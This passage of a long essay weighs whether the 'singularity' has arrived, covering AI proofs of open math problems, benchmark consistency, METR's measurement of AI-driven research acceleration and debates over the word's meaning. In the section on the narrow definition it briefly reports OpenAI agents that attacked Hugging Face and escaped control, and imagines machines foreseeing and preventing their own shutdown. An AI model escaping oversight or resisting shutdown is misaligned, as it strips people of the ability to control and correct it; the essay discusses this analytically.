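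The list included only problems that nobody had solved, so a score of 6% is not comparable to the same mark in an ordinary exam. Leech and colleagues estimate that an average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. Most of the results were general proofs. Only 21% were counterexamples, which a machine might conceivably find by searching through cases.

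One of them concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which is about where the zeta function equals zero. The relevant zeros all lie in a strip one unit wide, and the hypothesis is that they are all on its centre line. Until October, mathematicians had excluded zeros only from a narrowing sliver at each edge. OpenAI's model excluded them from an eighth of the strip's width on each side. Tim Santens wrote in Proofs and Prompts' collection of mathematicians' responses, *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), that he had considered such a result "complete science fiction".

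Six weeks later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the full hypothesis while working with internal Claude models (djbinder, 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*). djbinder calls the leading AI systems "superhuman at finding solutions to open mathematical problems" and writes that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems in the previous few months. "Superhuman" seems right here, at least compared with the best individual mathematician.

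This verdict covers only problem solving, but mathematicians also choose which questions to ask and explain the answers to one another. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promises better citations and exposition in future releases, which suggests that the model is worse at explaining proofs than at finding them. The originality of its work also varies. Leech and colleagues note that the zeta paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. But Roman Sauer, another mathematician in the Proofs and Prompts collection, found a favourite trick of his in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He called those solutions "deeply creative". The model had learned the trick from people, as Sauer's own students might, and had used it where he hadn't.

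The model was not especially reliable. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired fourteen others. Unreliability is less of a problem in mathematics than in most work, because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding it. About 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. A system that succeeds once in sixteen attempts can transform a field where people can recognise the successes, but it would not be safe for flying a plane.

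The amount of human help varied. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. However, the zeta result needed more than OpenAI's standard procedure, and the company published its prompts for only ten of the proofs. ABC News' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) describes a professional mathematician who had Claude's help with the Riemann hypothesis, so that proof is evidence about what the two could do together.

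Anthropic's result of 2 December is better evidence about what a machine can do alone. It settles the invariant subspace problem, which concerns operators, rules that move the points of an infinite-dimensional space while respecting addition and scaling. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every operator that stretches distances by no more than some fixed factor must map a smaller closed part of the space into itself. An internal Claude model constructed an operator that doesn't. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), by Go Check Yourself, rebuilt the formal proof, passed it through three independent checkers and confirmed that it addresses the original question. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved its presentation, roughly as an editor would for a human author.

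### Easy questions, sixteen times

A system that can prove theorems may still miscount the mugs in a picture. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, built a test from tasks of this kind, such as counting the mugs with no steam rising from them. They kept tasks that at least one leading model had failed at least once in four tries. Four people then attempted each task with only pen and paper, and the researchers discarded any task that fewer than three solved. After further checks, 136 tasks remained, each with three close variants, for a total of 544 questions.

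The researchers gave 18 models six tries at every question. Their strictest measure is the chance that a model gets all sixteen answers right when it answers each of the four versions four times. Even occasional mistakes lower this score sharply. If a model gets a question right in five of its six tries, the chance that four tries drawn from those six are all correct is only one in three.

| | Right on a single try | Right all sixteen times |
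|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| One person | 90.8% | Not measured |

Kelly and colleagues emphasise the difference between the two columns because people can't hand over important work to a system that fails unpredictably. Twelve of the 18 models beat the average person (bottom row) on a single try, at questions the researchers had selected because people find them easy. The human score is probably a little high, because the researchers had discarded the questions that people got wrong most often. That score covers only the 136 original tasks, but the variants were about equally hard for models.

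Nobody measured how consistent people are. The strict measure requires sixteen right answers in a row, so if people find the variants as hard as the originals, they can't score above their single-try score of 90.8%. They would score only about 21% if all their mistakes were random slips. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4%, give or take about four points, so it is probably more consistent than a typical person at these tasks. Whether the other models are too depends on how many human mistakes are slips. A small group of people would beat every model on single tries, because at least three of the four raters solved each original task and a majority vote would have scored 100%.

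People and models make very different mistakes. Across task categories, human and model accuracy were negatively correlated (−0.64). People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models had trouble counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy, and about 73% of the models' wrong answers were errors of visual perception. When Gemini 4 Carbon thought for longer, its score on the strict measure rose from 55% to 98% in mathematical and algorithmic tasks but only from 67% to 70% in visual ones. This is similar to Vinge's point that running a dog's mind faster wouldn't give it human insight.

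Whether such errors count against a machine's intelligence depends on which abilities the definition of intelligence includes. Poor eyesight doesn't make a mathematician less intelligent, but Hendrycks and colleagues make visual processing a tenth of their score. It is harder to excuse the 8% of wrong answers in which the model gave the standard solution to a familiar puzzle whose wording had changed, or accepted a false premise.

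### Marcus's ten tasks

Short questions can't test whether a machine can write a good book. In December 2024 Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, made a bet about ten longer tasks. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, expects AI systems to be able to do at least eight of them by the end of 2027:

1. Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions.
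2. Read a new novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without unsupported claims.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve its puzzles.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
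7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize.
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar.
9. Make paradigm-shifting scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.
10. Turn proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

Marcus and Brundage's terms deal with all four choices. Four tasks are at the level of ordinary adults, two at that of experts and four at the limit of the most proficient humans. Several tasks rule out certain kinds of error. Tasks 7 to 9 allow little or no human involvement, and the terms allow about a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks to adapt a system to any one task. Brundage will give $20,000 to charity if he loses, and Marcus will give $2,000 if he loses. They agreed that success at eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence of general intelligence.

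In the summer of 2026, Marcus said that AI could do "no more than two" of the tasks, but he didn't name them. He also presented the list as a test of whether AI is at least as good as the best human, a standard that suits writing Pulitzer-quality books but not following the plot of a film. A machine could fail tasks 7, 8 and 9 and still equal a typical adult, because almost every adult would fail them.

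His count predates the October results, which affect two of the tasks. The suggested test for task 10 requires the machine to convert all of twenty papers from different areas, built on mathematics already in formal libraries. Nobody has run that trial. But about 156 of the October results come with complete Lean proofs, and many of them are far harder than an ordinary paper, so current systems would probably pass or come close.

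Task 9 is more doubtful. Leech and colleagues consider at least three of the October results worthy of a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and the machine produced most of the release with little human help. A judge could still object that mathematics is not a science in the sense the bettors intended, or that a brilliant proof does not necessarily change how researchers in a field think.

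If both tasks now count and neither was among the original two, the total rises to four. Marcus's figure may therefore be out of date, but mathematics alone can't bring the total to the eight Brundage needs.

### One mind or several

The strongest results come from different systems. OpenAI and Anthropic used unreleased models for their proofs, while the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested are mostly commercial products. A single mind that surpasses the most capable humans would need to combine these strengths. The unreleased models may well combine them, but nobody has published a test of any of them across the whole range of human abilities. Even complete test results might not settle whether a machine meets the narrow definition, because it does not specify how far a large lead in mathematics can make up for weaknesses elsewhere.

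The stricter definitions are easier to judge. GPT-6.2 Astra failed on nearly every try at about 2% of the test's questions, although most people can solve questions like them. A machine that far surpassed everyone at every intellectual activity would not fail such questions so consistently.

| Threshold | Evidence | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Better than everyone at something | Calculators and chess programs | Met decades ago |
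| Better than any mathematician at solving open problems | Hundreds of results since October, many with computer-checked proofs | Met |
| As accurate as a typical person on short, easy questions | Up to 97.8% on a single try, against 90.8% for people | Met by most of the models tested |
| As consistent as a typical person on those questions | 92.4% for the best model, against a human ceiling of about 90.8% | Probably met by the best model, undecided for the others |
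| "Competent" general AI on the 2023 scale | Great strength in some areas, but no test across most cognitive tasks | Undecided |
| Full marks on the ten-ability AGI score | 57% for GPT-5, with nothing for memory storage | Not met in 2025, undecided for newer models |
| Eight of the ten tasks in the 2024 bet | Two at most in the summer, perhaps four now | Not shown; the deadline is the end of 2027 |
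| Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | The best model tested still fails some simple visual tasks | Not met |
| Smarter-than-human intelligence (the narrow definition) | Superhuman in mathematics, but no published test of one such system across the range | Undecided |
| Bostrom's superintelligence | A great lead in one broad domain, where he required many | Not shown |
| Good's ultraintelligent machine | Failures on questions that most people can answer | Not met by any model tested |

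## Whether AI progress now feeds on itself

Whether an intelligence explosion has begun depends on how fast AI is improving and what is driving the improvement, so tests of what a machine can do don't show whether one is under way. In an intelligence explosion, AI's own contribution would keep speeding up progress, with little added human effort or hardware. If progress sped up only because companies hired more researchers and bought more chips, it would stop speeding up when the money ran out.

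### Why doubling the speed once is not enough

Suppose AI's help doubles the pace of progress, so a step that used to take a year now takes six months. Later steps of the same size might also take six months each. Or each might take 20% longer than the one before, because researchers have already made the easy discoveries, or 20% less time, because better AI does better research.

| Months since the doubling | Steps completed if each takes 20% longer | Steps completed if each takes six months | Steps completed if each takes 20% less time |
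|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 24 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 7.2 |
| 29 | 3.7 | 4.8 | 15.2 |

Only the last column shows runaway progress. It would fit infinitely many steps into thirty months, so some physical limit would have to stop it before then. With steady six-month steps, AI progress stays at twice its earlier speed. After a year, though, the fastest and slowest cases differ by only half a step, which is much less than the margin of error in the best estimate of the current pace.

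### How much of the research AI does

AI can contribute to AI research at three levels. It can assist researchers who still do most of the work. It can do most of the research while people set goals and check results. Or it can run a closed loop, in which it chooses the questions, carries out the experiments and trains its successor without human help.

More automation doesn't guarantee runaway progress. A closed loop could slow down if each improvement were much harder to find than the last. Research could also speed up a great deal before AI had automated all of it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, accused Anthropic of overlooking this possibility in a risk report.

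Many of the published figures measure activity, which is easy to count. According to *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's engineers each produced about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they once had. The company called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day a human researcher worked. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, points out that this measures running time, so an agent that spends eight hours on a useless experiment adds as much to the total as one that spends them making a discovery.

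OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, comes closer to measuring the research itself. The company estimates that when researchers gave agents tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved checking on training runs, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model.

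The 46% covers only tasks that researchers chose to hand over, and they probably kept back those that seemed hopeless, so it doesn't measure AI's share of all OpenAI's research. If a project consisted entirely of such tasks, and agents did their 46% instantly with no need for checking, people would still do the other 54% at their old speed, and the project would go at most 1.85 times as fast. OpenAI wrote that "humans are still central to AI development". Its agents seem to do most of the work on some kinds of task and assist on others, so the process is still well short of a closed loop.

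### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence about the pace of progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data on model performance, computing power, staffing and AI use. They also interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees.

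METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score has risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

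Choices in the analysis can move the estimate anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. That could mean Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests than its rivals do. METR's judgement was "around twice", but it wouldn't be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The result applies only to tasks where it is clear what counts as a right answer.

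Including unreleased models raises the estimate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that it goes from about 1.7 to about 1.9 when the newest internal models are counted. He accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing a single jump, when the company introduced its Mythos models, and otherwise no change of pace, but he thinks the internal models rule this out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the pseudonymous forum user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump followed by a lasting rise to 1.63 times the old pace also fits quite well. This is one person's reading of a small number of points, but it matters because a jump from introducing a larger model would not repeat every year.

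Readers can't check the rest of METR's case. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR reports that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company's reason was that the material could help other developers speed up. METR found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the analysis behind that finding is redacted. METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not settle the argument.

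### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI alone would then have made it about 1.7 times as fast. METR is much less sure of this share than of the acceleration, and thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025.

Progress has sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI found that the trend became two to three times as steep with "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A better training method can speed up progress for a while even if people, rather than AI, invented it.

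More computing power is another candidate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train the models, doesn't explain the acceleration. But companies also need computers to test ideas before they train a model. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them more computers for experiments. He uses this formula:

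software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI doubles the amount of research labour and the company doubles the computing power for experiments, software progress goes twice as fast. With the extra labour alone, it would have gone only 1.46 times as fast, so AI accounts for a little under half of the speedup. Tadepalli also puts AI's share of the actual acceleration below 50%.

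This objection to the 80% figure is serious, although it rests on what Anthropic had reason to do. It also shows that the test for a runaway is hard to apply. The test excludes added hardware such as the extra computers, but Anthropic might have bought them because AI had made them more worthwhile. In that case, they would be part of a wider feedback loop that includes money and chip factories, but not of one that runs on software alone.

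Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates how much AI must have increased research labour if it has doubled the pace of progress (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Progress comes from larger training runs as well as better algorithms, so she estimates that algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, it has to rise by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. She settles on about ten times because ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

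*My picture of the present in AI*, an earlier estimate from 2026, works in the opposite direction. It estimates that AI makes engineers 1.6 times as fast, and that progress as a whole is therefore 1.15 or 1.2 times as fast. METR's measurement has overtaken the figure, but the reasoning is the same as Cotra's. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold boost, close to her tenfold estimate. This is weak support, because METR had warned in May that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such survey questions.

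Cotra's argument also means that a steady doubled pace would be more impressive than it looks, because AI would have to give researchers more help every year to offset the growing difficulty of the work. But a runaway would require the pace to rise.

### A threshold met in expectation

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra explains that the company meets it when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because AI is automating research.

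In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a fuller version, which Anthropic showed to METR but did not publish, called it plausible that the pace had more than doubled. It also reports that METR calculated from that version's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's mid-July models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though it agrees that their catastrophic risk was low.

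Early in November, Anthropic warned in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. On 10 November, it said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Based on METR's report, Cotra thinks the company had already crossed the threshold.

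It makes sense for a safety policy to rely on expectations, since precautions may take months to prepare, but an expectation is much weaker evidence about the present than a measurement. The threshold also concerns how fast progress is, not whether it is still speeding up, so a company could be observed to meet it and then stay at twice its old pace for a decade.

### Choosing the next experiment

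If computing power for experiments is scarce, AI could still speed up research by wasting less of it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill, called experimental taste, on eight research problems, such as choosing training data for a language model. The tested model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent ran them so that the score didn't depend on the model's programming ability. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single AI chip.

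Twenty-four experts, at least two for each problem, worked under the same limits. Jaffe and Sherburn compared models with the best human attempt on each problem. If the expert needed 20 hours to reach some score and a model needed 10, the model was twice as efficient. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

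From 2023 until December 2025, this efficiency doubled about every 14 months, and since then it has doubled about every three. A model that picks better experiments can get more out of the same computers, which is one way for AI research to feed on itself. The models now reach a good result much sooner, but Jaffe and Sherburn also compared the best results the models reached within 40 hours and found no acceleration. By that measure, the models have improved at a steady rate since 2023, doubling every 14.6 months.

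Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 model submissions and found no invented components. Nearly all the submissions tuned or combined known methods. The human experts' submissions contained no inventions either, which weakens this as evidence against the models. A problem that takes 40 hours on one chip may not require any.

The test also leaves out the choice of which problems to work on. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced researchers compared pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The model Fable 5 picked the proposal they preferred 60% of the time, compared with 50% for chance and an estimated 77% for a human researcher. According to The Decoder, Anthropic considers it "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods can produce that kind of judgement, but adds that most progress between rare breakthroughs comes from incremental work, which AI now handles well.

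Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, which uses "singularity" in its own sense. In a "taste-only singularity", better taste alone keeps doubling AI's boost to research, with each doubling coming sooner than the last. Using the new trend raised the model's probability of this from 51% to 88%. Jaffe and Sherburn call the result a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the parts of taste they didn't measure, including the choice of problems, improve as fast as the part they did.

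### Experiments and computing power

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have contributed most of the growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Some people doubt that AI can improve itself much because they think, contrary to Kaplan, that its progress comes mainly from ever larger training runs. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, and outsiders have usually overestimated the number.

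This makes a software runaway more plausible, because AI can help find algorithms but can't instantly produce a data centre. Yet Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers discover better algorithms by running experiments, so even if AI can propose many ideas quickly, testing them still takes compute.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a 2026 paper by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, estimates how strong the feedback would have to be. As Jaffe and Sherburn summarise it, each extra point on the Epoch index must raise research effort by about 17% for algorithmic progress to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual increase at about 9%, short of that threshold, based on the speed-ups that companies report. Their calculation left out research taste. When Jaffe and Sherburn add it, progress sustains itself over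 most of the plausible range, provided that AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. If a third of the spending still goes to human researchers, progress sustains itself only in the upper half of the range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of the budget.

On these estimates, whether AI progress runs away depends on the degree of automation. AI that assists people speeds up their work without causing a runaway, but a closed loop might cause one if today's trend in taste continues. The estimates all depend on that trend, which is less than a year old and comes from problems far smaller than those AI companies work on.

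### The definitions and the missing measurement

METR's findings suggest that the loosest definitions based on self-improvement have been met. If the singularity is the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution, as Axios put it, it has probably happened at Anthropic. The findings also fit Altman's picture of feedback loops that start weak and close gradually.

These findings don't show an intelligence explosion in Good's or Chalmers's sense, which requires each machine to design a better one until machines far surpass people. Davidson and colleagues would count a single large speed-up as an explosion if AI had replaced the human researchers, but it hasn't. The findings also don't bear on the narrow definition, since a smarter-than-human mind could exist in a laboratory where progress was slowing down. For the economic definition, one company's test scores provide little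 evidence about whether growth is accelerating.

To tell whether AI progress is running away, one would have to time several successive, equal gains in capability and record how many people and how much experimental computing each one took. The companies have most of this data. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers publish how much of their research AI performs and how they divide up their computing power. Those figures and a trustworthy measure of progress would be nearly enough to settle the question.

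Measuring progress may be the hardest part. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of METR's next update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed using pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in response, but he notes that loss doesn't reflect the second stage, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code.

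A large enough change in even an imperfect index could be informative. Anthropic's score is now rising by about 29 points a year, by dprkay's reading of the graph. Another 29 points over the next year would mean the company had kept up its doubled pace. In the table's runaway scenario, the second year brings about twice as much progress as the first, which here would be roughly 60 points. If Anthropic gained that much while its staff and experimental computing grew no faster than before, and no new training method explained it, AI's own contribution would be the most likely cause.

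## Whether to keep the word narrow, drop it or accept broad use

Machines have passed some of the thresholds that people call the singularity but not others, so whether it has happened depends partly on what the word should mean. Some people want to reserve the word for the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. Others have stopped using it, and many more use it for almost any great technological change and see no harm in that.

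### The case for the narrow definition

Yudkowsky complained that most of the definitions he had heard outside his three schools "lack separate premises and conclusions". For example, if someone defines the singularity as a period when technology completely transforms human life, they can only say what will happen in that period by repeating the definition. The narrow definition supplies only a premise, that somebody creates a mind smarter than any human. People then have to argue for the consequences they expect, such as faster research or a loss of human control, and they could be right about one and wrong about the other.

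Yudkowsky's own work contains an argument of this kind. He writes that Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he knows that he would then kill people and he doesn't want to. By the same reasoning, a mind that can precisely modify itself will tend to keep its original goals, so the goals of the first mind smart enough to improve itself may determine the future. The argument has gaps, since a mind might change its goals by accident or rewrite itself before it could predict the results well. But critics can find these gaps because the argument starts from a particular kind of mind. They could not argue this way from a steeply rising curve, because it doesn't specify who or what is making the decisions.

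Some rival definitions easily pass Yudkowsky's test, including Good's intelligence explosion and the economists' models in which machines take over production and research. The narrow definition has the advantage of assuming less than these do, but that is also why Hanson found nothing in it to calculate with.

Forecasts are easier to compare when they assume less. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Yudkowsky reminded the science journalist John Horgan that two events together can never be more probable than either one alone. People forget this when extra details make a story more vivid. In 1982, experts at a forecasting congress gave a higher probability to a Russian invasion of Poland together with a complete breakdown of diplomatic relations with the Soviet Union than a separate group gave to the breakdown alone.

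Suppose two forecasters agree that there is a 60% chance of smarter-than-human AI by some date, a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion would follow it, and a 50% chance that the explosion would make the future unpredictable. The chance of all three is 15%. If one forecaster uses "the singularity" to mean only smarter-than-human AI and the other uses it to mean all three, the first will announce 60% and the second 15%, and they will seem to disagree.

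Writers easily add extra conditions to their definitions. In *The Singularity Principles*, the futurist David Wood begins the chapter *What is the Singularity?* by equating the singularity with the creation of AGI. A few lines later, he defines it as a radical discontinuity in human history, triggered by AIs that are "comprehensively more intelligent than humans". If such AIs appeared and history went on much as before, a singularity would have occurred under the narrow definition but not under Wood's second one.

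Under the narrow definition, a claim that the singularity has happened can also be false. It would have been false in 1997, because Deep Blue could only play chess. An executive who made the claim today would have to name a mind that surpasses the most capable humans in general, and could not defend it by pointing to a popular product. Outsiders can't yet refute such a claim about the strongest unreleased models, because that would take a test across the whole range of human abilities, and nobody has published one for any of those models.

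Finally, the narrow definition picks out a particular danger. In an economy where robots of ordinary ability build more robots and output doubles every year, the owners might misuse the robots, and many people might lose their jobs. But people would still give the orders, and a government that noticed a problem could close the factories. Machines that could outthink the government might foresee the closure and prevent it.

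Loss of control doesn't always require a smarter mind, though. In *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, a 2014 exchange between the futurist George Dvorsky and the novelist Ramez Naam, Dvorsky argued that the real threat comes from narrow but powerful AI. He imagined a growing number of expert systems that act too fast for people to follow. Naam replied that people already deal with spam, botnets and high-frequency trading, and have built firewalls and filters in response. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 also escaped control for a time, and nobody has shown that they were smarter than the people who built them.

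Firewalls are effective partly because their builders are about as clever as their attackers. Dvorsky expected a superintelligence to get past firewalls. That is a good reason to have a separate name for minds that surpass ours, but such minds are only one source of the control problem.

### The case for dropping the word

Several of the people who have thought most about smarter-than-human intelligence no longer call its arrival the singularity. Yudkowsky writes on his website that the term had a much narrower meaning when his institute began and has since acquired "all sorts of unsavory connotations". He advises readers to "forget the word". He told Horgan that he had stopped using the term, which had become "a suitcase word" with too many incompatible meanings.

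He kept the idea. Immediately after giving this advice, he restated the narrow definition without using the word "singularity", saying that technology may soon break the upper limit on intelligence that has held for tens of thousands of years. He also explained the intelligence explosion to Horgan without the word, as a question of whether each improvement an AI makes to itself would lead to a bigger one.

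Horgan called the singularity an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy. Yudkowsky answered that some people will be escapist whatever the truth about self-improving AI, so nobody can learn that truth by psychoanalysing them. His answer is easier to accept when the argument is about self-improvement than about "the singularity", a word many people associate with its fans.

Bostrom gave similar reasons for avoiding the word "singularity" in *Superintelligence* (2014). He wrote that people had used it "confusedly in many disparate senses" and that it had gathered an "aura of techno-utopian connotations". Most of these senses and connotations were irrelevant to his argument, so he wrote about an intelligence explosion and machine superintelligence instead. He also did not want his argument to depend on fitting curves to past economic growth. In 1998 he had still hoped that people would agree on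 what the word meant.

The Singularity Institute's change of name gives only limited support for dropping the word. The institute, renamed MIRI, explained that it had agreed to the change when Singularity University acquired the Singularity Summit, so that people would not confuse the two organisations (MIRI, 2013). Its market research also found that researchers could feel awkward about working somewhere whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". MIRI did not complain that "singularity" had lost its meaning, and its mission still referred to "smarter-than-human intelligence". But if outsiders might confuse a research institute with a school for executives because both used the word, it can't have conveyed much to them.

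Dvorsky and Naam disagreed about much else but agreed to retire the word, and their exchange shows why. *Popular Science* had described Naam as a "Singularity skeptic", yet he was completely certain that people could, in principle, create smarter-than-human machines. He doubted only that they would do so as soon as enthusiasts expected. Dvorsky first treated the singularity as another name for the intelligence explosion, but later in the conversation he defined it as a blind spot in people's predictions.

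Naam objected that a singularity in mathematics is a division by zero, whereas a machine twice as smart as a human would not become infinitely smart. His definition is too strict, because the corner in the graph of |x| is also a mathematical singularity. He was more convincing about the word's effect on people's reasoning. People who worry about disease, poverty or climate change hear that the singularity will solve these problems. If they heard instead that a machine somewhat smarter than the best scientists would do so, they would probably ask how.

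### What the replacement terms gain and lose

With the separate terms "superintelligence" and "intelligence explosion", a writer can say that they expect one without the other, which is hard to express with "singularity" alone. But neither term matches the narrow definition exactly, because a mind only slightly smarter than the best human would meet Vinge's definition. "Smarter-than-human intelligence" is accurate but clumsy, and it refers to a kind of mind, so people still need a phrase for the moment when the first such mind appears.

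Dario Amodei's preferred term, reported by Axios as "the AI exponential", has no threshold to argue about, and it implies a claim that could be wrong. Exponential growth has a fixed doubling time, so if METR is right that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before, a single exponential no longer fits. But the term doesn't specify what is growing. It also doesn't mark the point Vinge cared about most, when humans stop being the most intelligent minds around.

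People stretch the new terms too. Quillette (2024) treats superintelligence, the singularity, strong AI and AGI as names for the same thing. In September 2026, US President Donald Trump said he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). If everyone did this, the word would apply even to spam filters. Still, readers can partly correct such uses because "super" means "above", whereas they can't tell from the word "singularity" whether it requires a smarter mind.

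Dropping the word also has a drawback, because when careful writers abandon it, others keep using it and readers still have to work out what those others mean. Altman and Musk, for example, took it up more than a decade after Dvorsky and Naam agreed to retire it.

### The case for broad use

The argument for accepting broad use is that words mean what people use them to mean. Most people who say "singularity" have probably never read Vinge, so his 1993 essay doesn't determine what they mean by it.

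The argument from common usage is largely right about language. Physicists define work as force multiplied by the distance something moves, so holding a heavy box still for an hour involves no work on the box. The everyday meaning of "work" is also correct English, but physicists don't use it in their equations. Likewise, someone who calls cheap solar power part of the singularity isn't misusing the word, but it is a mistake to use evidence for one meaning to support a claim that depends on another. Common usage also doesn't support any particular broad meaning, since Sandberg found nine in the literature.

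Defenders of broad use can also point out that Ulam's sentence about his conversation with von Neumann was published in 1958, long before Vinge wrote about the singularity, and concerns accelerating progress in general. But a word's older meaning has no special authority. For example, "computer" once meant a person who did calculations. People also disagree about the original meaning of "singularity". Yudkowsky credits Vinge with coining the word and considers the Event Horizon its original sense. Much of today's broad use also goes beyond Ulam's sentence, which is about the end of human affairs as we know them. Some of the advances now included, such as better 3D printers, are unlikely to cause that.

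The complaint that "smarter" is vague too is harder to answer. Suppose a machine scores 10 in mathematics and 2 in vision, while the best human scores 5 in each. The machine's weighted average is higher than the human's only if mathematics gets more than 3/8 of the weight, so someone who gives it half will call the machine smarter, and someone who gives it a quarter will not. The best AI systems of late 2026 are in roughly this position, excelling at mathematics but misreading some simple pictures, so the vagueness now matters in practice.

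A vague word can still have clear cases. A machine that scored 10 and 6 would be smarter than this human however the two scores were weighted, and one that scored 4 and 2 would not be smarter under any weighting. People who disagree about the cases in between can publish their weights and see exactly where they differ. Broad definitions are vague in the same way, and their users must also decide how fast change must be and which changes count.

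In the most extreme cases, the broad and narrow meanings might refer to the same event. Bostrom found it hard to imagine an economy doubling within weeks without minds much faster and more efficient than ours. If he is right, we could infer from such growth that those minds existed. Most of what people now call the singularity is far less dramatic and doesn't support that inference.

### How bills define superintelligence

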